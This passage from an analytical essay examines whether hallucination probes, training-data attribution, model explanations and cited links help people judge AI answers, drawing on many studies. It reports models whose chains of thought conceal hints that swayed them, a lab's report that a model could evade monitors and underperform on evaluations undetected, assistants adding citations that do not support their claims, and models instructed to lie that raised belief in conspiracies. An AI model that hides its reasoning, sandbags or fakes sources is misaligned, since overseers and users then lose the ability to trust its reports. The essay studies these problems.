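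The probes also worked on text from other models, with an AUC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Someone without access to a closed model's activations could therefore run its answer through an open-weight model and apply a probe there. The result also suggests that much of what the probes detect is not specific to the model that wrote the answer. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model has not learned some of the facts that a larger one states correctly. This would make the strongest closed models harder to check.

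### What a flag is worth

The adapted probe flags roughly 70 per cent of false items in long answers, but also 10 per cent of true ones. The chance that a flagged item is false also depends on the proportion of all items that are false.

Suppose a model's answers contain 1,000 names and dates, of which 100 are false. The probe flags 70 of the 100 false items and 90 of the 900 true ones. Of the 160 flagged items, 70 are false, or 44 per cent. Among the 840 it doesn't flag, 30 are false, or 3.6 per cent. The result changes a great deal with the starting share:

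| False items per 1,000 | False items flagged | True items flagged | Chance that a flagged item is false | Chance that an unflagged item is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 98 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 44% | 3.6% |
| 400 | 280 | 60 | 82% | 18% |

A flag on "1962" would be a good reason to look the date up. But in the first two rows, the flagged date is more likely to be right than wrong, so a user who rejected every flagged item would discard more true statements than false ones. As a model improves, a larger share of the flags are false alarms, unless the probe improves too.

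Developers could also use the score to stop a model from answering. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 attempted about 80 per cent of the questions and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Stopping it whenever a token scored too high made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues judged the method not reliable enough for production use. No widely used chatbot appears to show users a score computed from its activations, though a developer could use one internally without announcing it.

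### How much the activations add

Even when a probe of a model's internals detects unreliable answers well, the output alone might have been enough to detect them. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the information available from the output into one strong detector. Adding the activations raised its AUC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. An auditor with all that output information would therefore lose very little on open-ended questions by not having the activations.

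*PARALLAX* (2026), by contrast, argues that detectors must read the model's internals, because the probabilities of individual tokens hardly distinguished hallucinated answers from well-founded ones (AUC 0.54 on one benchmark and 0.51 on another). But it based this conclusion on token probabilities alone, a much weaker baseline than a detector that combines several kinds of output information. The comparison by Li, Ma and Wang is the better test of what internal access adds.

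Many published detectors may also score well because of how researchers built the benchmarks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of errors in financial calculations, warns that reported progress is highly sensitive to such choices. In *PARALLAX*, five methods that read internal states scored close to chance on every dataset, and only two independent methods were consistently better. Researchers sometimes train probes on answers they supplied instead of answers the model generated, and in live use such a probe can give high scores where it should give low ones.

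The Jacobian lens, a newer technique, doesn't need labels for right and wrong answers. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens lists the words that a layer's activations make the model more likely to write, now or later, based on their average effect across 1,000 prompts. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. The lens listed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the output.

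The lens has also shown "fake" and "fictional" when a model was in a safety test, so a similar word might appear when a model invents a reference. *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, an online summary of the research, lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't involve these representations, so the lens may show nothing when a model gives a date. Even a clear reading would show what the model is disposed to write, which can be wrong.

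### Falsehoods that look like knowledge

All these signals are better at catching guesses than wrong answers that a model gives because its training strongly linked two things. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may write that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated these two kinds of error in Llama 3 and Mistral models. They asked each model 12,293 factual questions. For every wrong answer, they blocked attention from the name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average change for right answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that it depended on something the model had learned about the name. They called the other errors "unassociated".

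| Result for Llama 3 | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUC of existing detectors | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Share the model declined after training to decline them | 33% | 82% |

The activations for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether the answer is true.

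The researchers sorted the errors by how strongly they depended on the name, which explains part of this similarity. They acknowledge this, but found the same pattern when they interfered with other parts of the computation. They tested only short prompts on two fairly small models, and did not check whether the corpus contained the false statements.

Associated errors were a minority overall, but they were more common for well-known subjects. In the most popular group, the model answered 52 per cent of questions correctly, made associated errors on 14 per cent and unassociated errors on 34 per cent. Associated errors, which are hard to detect, therefore made up nearly three in ten errors in that group, compared with about one in a hundred in the least popular group. People probably ask about famous subjects more often, so a detector may perform worse in everyday use than on a test full of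 obscure names.

Repeated sampling gives similar evidence. Orgad and colleagues had their models answer each trivia question 30 times and trained probes to recognise different patterns in the answers. The probes had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that produced many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. The consistency check by Kalai and colleagues would also miss those errors, because the two answers it compares would agree.

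Other results suggest that the limit isn't absolute. Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among the 30 answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. Accuracy also rose substantially where the model usually answered wrongly, provided that at least one of the 30 answers was right. The activations must have contained some information about the right answer that the model's usual answer did not reflect.

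*PARALLAX* tested detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models tend to answer by repeating common misconceptions. The best method had an AUC of 0.73, and 0.81 on a 72-billion-parameter model. These scores are well above chance but far from good enough to determine whether a single answer is reliable.

Probes can sometimes detect misconceptions, perhaps because the training data also contains corrections. Some pages repeat the myth about the Great Wall and others correct it, so a model can learn both the claim and the correction. If no page contradicted a planted falsehood about a drug, a probe would have no such correction to detect.

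## Do explanations and sources help people judge answers?

The fourth premise of the case for access is that the user, or someone acting for the user, can act on what access reveals. A warning sign inside a model helps users only if it reaches them and helps them judge the answer more accurately. Deployed chatbots show the model's stated reasons and links to web pages, but seldom matches in the training data or readings of activations. Most experiments on people study the stated reasons and links.

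The experiments measure three outcomes. Trust is people's confidence in the model or in their final answer. Accuracy is the share of questions they get right after seeing the model's answer. Over-reliance is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong.

People's accuracy can improve while their over-reliance on the model gets worse. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. At first, people accept 80 of the right answers and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so they end up right on 85 questions. If a new display then leads them to accept every answer, they end up right on 90 questions but accept twice as many wrong answers as before.

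### Reasons that a model states

If a user asks the model why it dated the Space Needle to 1962, the model can write a paragraph of reasons. It generates them by predicting tokens, as it does all its text, so they may not describe the computation that produced the date. An explanation is called faithful if it does describe that computation.

In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers compared the model's explanation of how it added two numbers with the computation it had actually used. When they asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. Inside the model, one set of features estimated the sum while another calculated that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, and the model presumably learned the description from texts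 that teach it.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested whether the chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and looked at cases where the model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

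*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separated the working from the final answer in 12 open-weight models. In 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the model, the acknowledgement appeared as follows:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the working | 55.4% |
| In both the working and the answer | about 32% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

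Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases. The working was much more informative here than in the study by Chen and co-authors. But the two studies used different models, and disclosure rates varied widely with the model and the kind of hint, so the difference doesn't show that models have become more likely to disclose hints.

Ordinary questions can also contain hints. A user might ask, "The Space Needle was built for the 1964 fair, wasn't it?" The model may agree because of the suggestion, then give a reason about the fair that doesn't mention the suggestion. The user would mistake a repetition of their own guess for independent confirmation.

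Asking a model to check the reasoning behind an answer is not a reliable way to find errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that use a clearly illogical step to reach an answer and don't acknowledge it. In a separate chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions to 69 questions. It flagged a step in all 13 solutions where people had confirmed such an error, but also in 40 others.

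Chains of thought may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected. These findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. The tests concerned sabotage and similar behaviour, so they don't show whether Astra gives honest reasons for an answer such as a date. But OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

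Many users assume that the reasons a language model gives reflect how it reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Nine thought its responses at least partly explained how it had arrived at the answer, some because it had laid out steps or cited sources. Three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly disagreed.

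### Pages that an assistant cites

Assistants that search the web add what they find to the model's input and display links beside the answer. These links come from the search rather than the training corpus, so they don't show where the model first learned a fact.

The user with the Space Needle question still needs a reliable page that contains the date. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how often cited pages contain the claims they are cited for. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent, a significant sourcing problem in 31 per cent and a significant accuracy error in 20 per cent.

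Sourcing problems included missing links and links to pages that did not exist or did not contain the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described some links as "ceremonial citations", added to give an impression of research. Perplexity's answer to a question about renaming the Gulf of Mexico listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The other six included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. A user who counted links would have overestimated how well the answer was supported.

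The products varied widely around the average. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini therefore accounted for more than half of these problems in the study.

The broadcasters had an interest in the result, since they compete with assistants for readers and some are in legal disputes with AI companies. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which most users wouldn't do. The products have also changed since then. Even between the BBC's first test, published in February 2025, and this one, the share of its answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent.

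A newer test, commissioned by the New York Times from the start-up Oumi, looked at AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results (*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reprinted in the Miami Herald). Oumi ran the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA through Google Search in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 per cent, but correct answers became harder to check, because the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37 to 56 per cent.

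Oumi reports that only 39 per cent of the newer summaries were both correct and fully supported. Another 9 per cent were wrong, so about 52 per cent were correct without full support. Out of every 100 summaries, a user who rejected all those without full support would discard about 52 correct ones to avoid at most 9 wrong ones. Incomplete support is a reason to check an answer further, but it is weak evidence that the answer is false.

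The standard was also strict, because a summary with the right date counted as unsupported if it included one unsupported side remark. The testers compared each claim with the extracts that Google's links pointed to, so they could have missed support elsewhere on a page. They judged support with their own software, which their company has a commercial interest in promoting, though a manual check of 25 correct summaries found few mistakes. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. That is a good reason not to treat 91 per cent as the accuracy of everyday searches, but it is a weaker objection to the trend, because both rounds used the same questions.

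### Supporting an answer and producing it

A cited page supports an answer if it states what the answer states. It produced the answer if the model would have answered differently without it. A page can do either without the other. For example, a page could support an answer without having produced it if the model learned the date 1962 in pre-training and wrote it from its parameters, while the software displayed a museum page that gives the same date.

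Several of the newspaper's examples show why the difference matters. When someone asked Google when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the summary linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him, but claimed there was no record of his induction. Google had found the right page, so better search would not have fixed the error. Another summary dated the opening of Bob Marley's home as a museum to 1987. The museum opened in May 1986, and a Wikipedia page among the links gave both years. That page may have caused the mistake, but a careful reader could also have used it to spot the error.

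An answer can be false even when the page it came from supports it. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists, citing a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's summary repeated the ranking.

Testing whether a retrieved page produced an answer takes far less computation than testing a training page, because a developer can remove the retrieved page from the model's input and run the question again without retraining. As with training pages, though, removing one page may not change the answer if others give the same date.

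Outsiders usually can't run this test on a commercial assistant because they don't know what text the model received. Oumi acknowledges that Gemini may have used other parts of the linked pages or sources that Google did not list.

The user only needs to know whether a trustworthy page supports the date. The developer needs to know what caused a wrong answer, because a bad search result and a misreading of a good one need different fixes. People easily confuse evidence for an answer with an explanation of how it was produced. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues considered a citation an explanation because it implied that the information came from that source.

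### Telling people about the training data

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, designed short descriptions of the data used to train machine-learning systems and studied how people responded. The descriptions answered questions in five categories, according to *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, Anik's summary of the project. All 17 people interviewed in the first study reacted positively and wanted to know more about training data. Nine had not known that such systems could be unfair.

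In a second study, participants saw descriptions for four systems. Anik and Bunt concluded that the descriptions could affect how people judge a system's trustworthiness and help them assess its fairness. This is evidence about trust in a system as a whole. For example, a person who learns that a speech recogniser had little training on their accent has good reason to expect mistakes. But the findings don't show whether people become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the research predates ChatGPT.

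The same researchers, Anik and Bunt, later warned in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023) that such descriptions can do harm, and proposed using them to study how explanations mislead people. A user could plausibly read about a large, carefully filtered corpus and conclude that the model's date for the Space Needle must be right.

It is also unclear how much users want explanations based on training data. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) found that end users were open to them but did not necessarily prioritize them. They mainly wanted explanations to improve their interaction with the model.

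### An experiment with explanations and links

After watching people use ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering, they saw a response from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The response came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The researchers generated the explanations with ChatGPT and took the links from Perplexity. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

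| What people saw | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links made people agree more often when Theta was right and less often when it was wrong, reducing over-reliance (agreement with wrong answers) from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent. But links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. A developer who measured only confidence would have rated explanations and links about equally and missed their opposite effects on over-reliance.

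The best display depends on how often the assistant is right. Because Theta was right half the time, links alone gave the highest average accuracy, 52.6 per cent, just ahead of links with an explanation at 51.5 per cent. If people reacted the same way to an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time, links with an explanation would give 74.2 per cent and links alone 69.2 per cent. Most mistakes would then come from rejecting right answers, and a person who accepted every answer would still do better, scoring 90 per cent. However, people would probably trust such an assistant more than Theta, and Kim and colleagues say that researchers should test whether an assistant's accuracy changes these effects.

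Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may also click more, so this comparison is not a fair test of whether clicking helps. Even with good sources, 63 per cent of the people who opened at least one link beside a wrong answer still gave that answer.

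Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its own figures were about 213 million people for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it did not. With only three such explanations, some of the difference may come from the questions.

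### Explanations compared with retrieved passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's explanation is a good substitute for reading sources, which could save users time. The study had 80 crowdworkers, who each judged 20 claims. Half of the claims were true, and the writers of all the claims had tried to make them hard to judge. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or both. The fifth group saw GPT-3.5's arguments for and against each claim.

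On average, passages and explanations helped about equally. Accuracy was 59 per cent with no help, 73 per cent with passages and 74 per cent with an explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. The averages conceal what happened on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, about 22 per cent of the total:

| What people saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
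|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation of a claim was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests that they did not notice anything unusual. Adding the evidence passages did not significantly reduce the harm. Showing arguments for and against the claim did reduce it, but people then lost much of the benefit of correct explanations.

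GPT-3.5 made many more mistakes than current models do, so wrong explanations are now rarer, though they may be no easier to spot. The passages were also unusually good, because every claim came from Wikipedia and the search covered only Wikipedia. Ten passages from a training corpus that mixes encyclopaedias with forums and synthetic text would probably help less.

### Persuasion and trust

The wrong explanations in both experiments were short and static. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues studied conversations instead in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie.

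The models could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and the researchers did not find that they were consistently better at lowering it. Participants whom the model had steered towards a conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI, than those who had heard the case against the theory.

Some results were more encouraging. Large changes in belief came more often from arguments against a conspiracy theory than from arguments for one, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguments for a theory. An ordinary assistant also isn't instructed to promote conspiracy theories. But the experiments show that a high trust rating is poor evidence that an explanation or a display of sources helped people. To measure whether it helped, researchers have to know which answers are right and count how many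 people accept them.

### When checking is easier than solving

These mixed results fit *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), which argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld judge success by whether a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone.

Their clearest example is a maze. Suppose an AI system reports that a route to the exit exists. Without an explanation, a person must trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. But a drawn route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. Similarly, a trustworthy page that gives 1962 supports the Space Needle answer, but an irrelevant page doesn't show that the date is wrong.

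Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer:

| Explanation | Tasks | Tasks where person and AI together beat both alone |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed verification | 5 | 5 |
| Did not allow verification | 24 | 3 |

In those last three tasks, people working with the AI also did better than people alone or the AI alone when they saw only its recommendation and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. Many of the explanations that failed showed which words or facts had most influenced the system, for example in predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Such explanations may describe the system's reasoning, but they don't let anyone check the prediction.

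The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. The two experiments with sources also suggest that giving people the opportunity to verify answers is not enough. Most participants who saw Theta's answers never opened a link. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who had both passages and an explanation were right about 77 per cent of the time (calculated from the published figures), while GPT-3.5 alone was right 78 per cent of the time. At two and a half minutes per claim, checking an answer with 20 claims would also take 50 minutes.

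On this view, an explanation hardly needs to be faithful to the model's computation if a reader can use it to check the answer. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That was not how it computed the sum, but a reader can follow the steps and confirm that the answer is 95. A faithful account would describe an estimate of the sum's size and a separate calculation of its last digit, which would be harder to check. Faithfulness matters when the user needs to know what influenced the model, such as whether it relied on a misleading hint.

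The same test applies to each kind of information that could accompany the Space Needle answer:

| What the user sees | What the user can check | Does it make the date easier to verify? |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a retrieved page | Whether the page gives the date, and who published it | Yes, if the page contains the claim and the user opens it |
| Word-for-word match from the corpus | The same, if the match comes with a web address | Sometimes, but the search favours pages that agree with the answer |
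| Influence scores | Which training passages made the answer more probable | Sometimes, but influential passages often don't state the fact |
| Location in a layer | Which part of the model carries the answer | No, because nothing there concerns the history of Seattle |

A score from a hallucination probe doesn't verify anything either, but it could help users decide what to check. If an answer contains 20 names and dates and the user has time to check three, they could use the scores to choose which three. They would still need a source to verify each one. None of the experiments above tested this use.

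### People who can use what lay users can't

A supporter of access could reply that the right audience is developers, journalists and regulators rather than ordinary users. They have more time and skill, and users benefit if they find faults and get them fixed. Fok and Weld's argument is compatible with this, since it covers only people deciding whether to accept a particular recommendation. They also say that explanations of a system's reasoning may well help with debugging.

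There is little evidence yet that experts make good use of training-data attribution. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* found that the practitioners interviewed knew little about these methods and didn't use them. Developers relied mainly on their own experience to select data. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) interviewed six machine-learning developers and gave 31 a realistic scenario to work through. It identified tasks for which developers could find such explanations useful, including some that involve grouping training examples, but it doesn't show that the explanations help them fix more errors. The auditing contest described earlier is better evidence of what experts can achieve, though it involved only four teams. The three teams with access to the model's parameters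 and training data found its hidden aim.

Journalists have shown how intermediaries can help people judge answers. In the EBU study, broadcasters checked 2,709 answers against their sources, which no individual reader would do. Readers could learn from the results which assistant had the worst sourcing, and developers could learn which kinds of error to fix. The BBC's own results improved between its two tests, although nobody has shown that the first test caused the improvement. The journalists needed only the answers, the links and knowledge of the subject, not the training corpus or the models' activations. With the corpus, they could also have investigated why an assistant repeated a false claim that it had not retrieved.

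Users benefit from such findings only if developers act on them or the warnings reach the public. BBC research published alongside the second test found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The BBC had published its first results eight months earlier, reporting significant problems in more than half of the answers. Even if a journalist warns that an assistant often cites pages that don't contain its claims, a reader still has to open the page about the Space Needle to check whether it gives the date.
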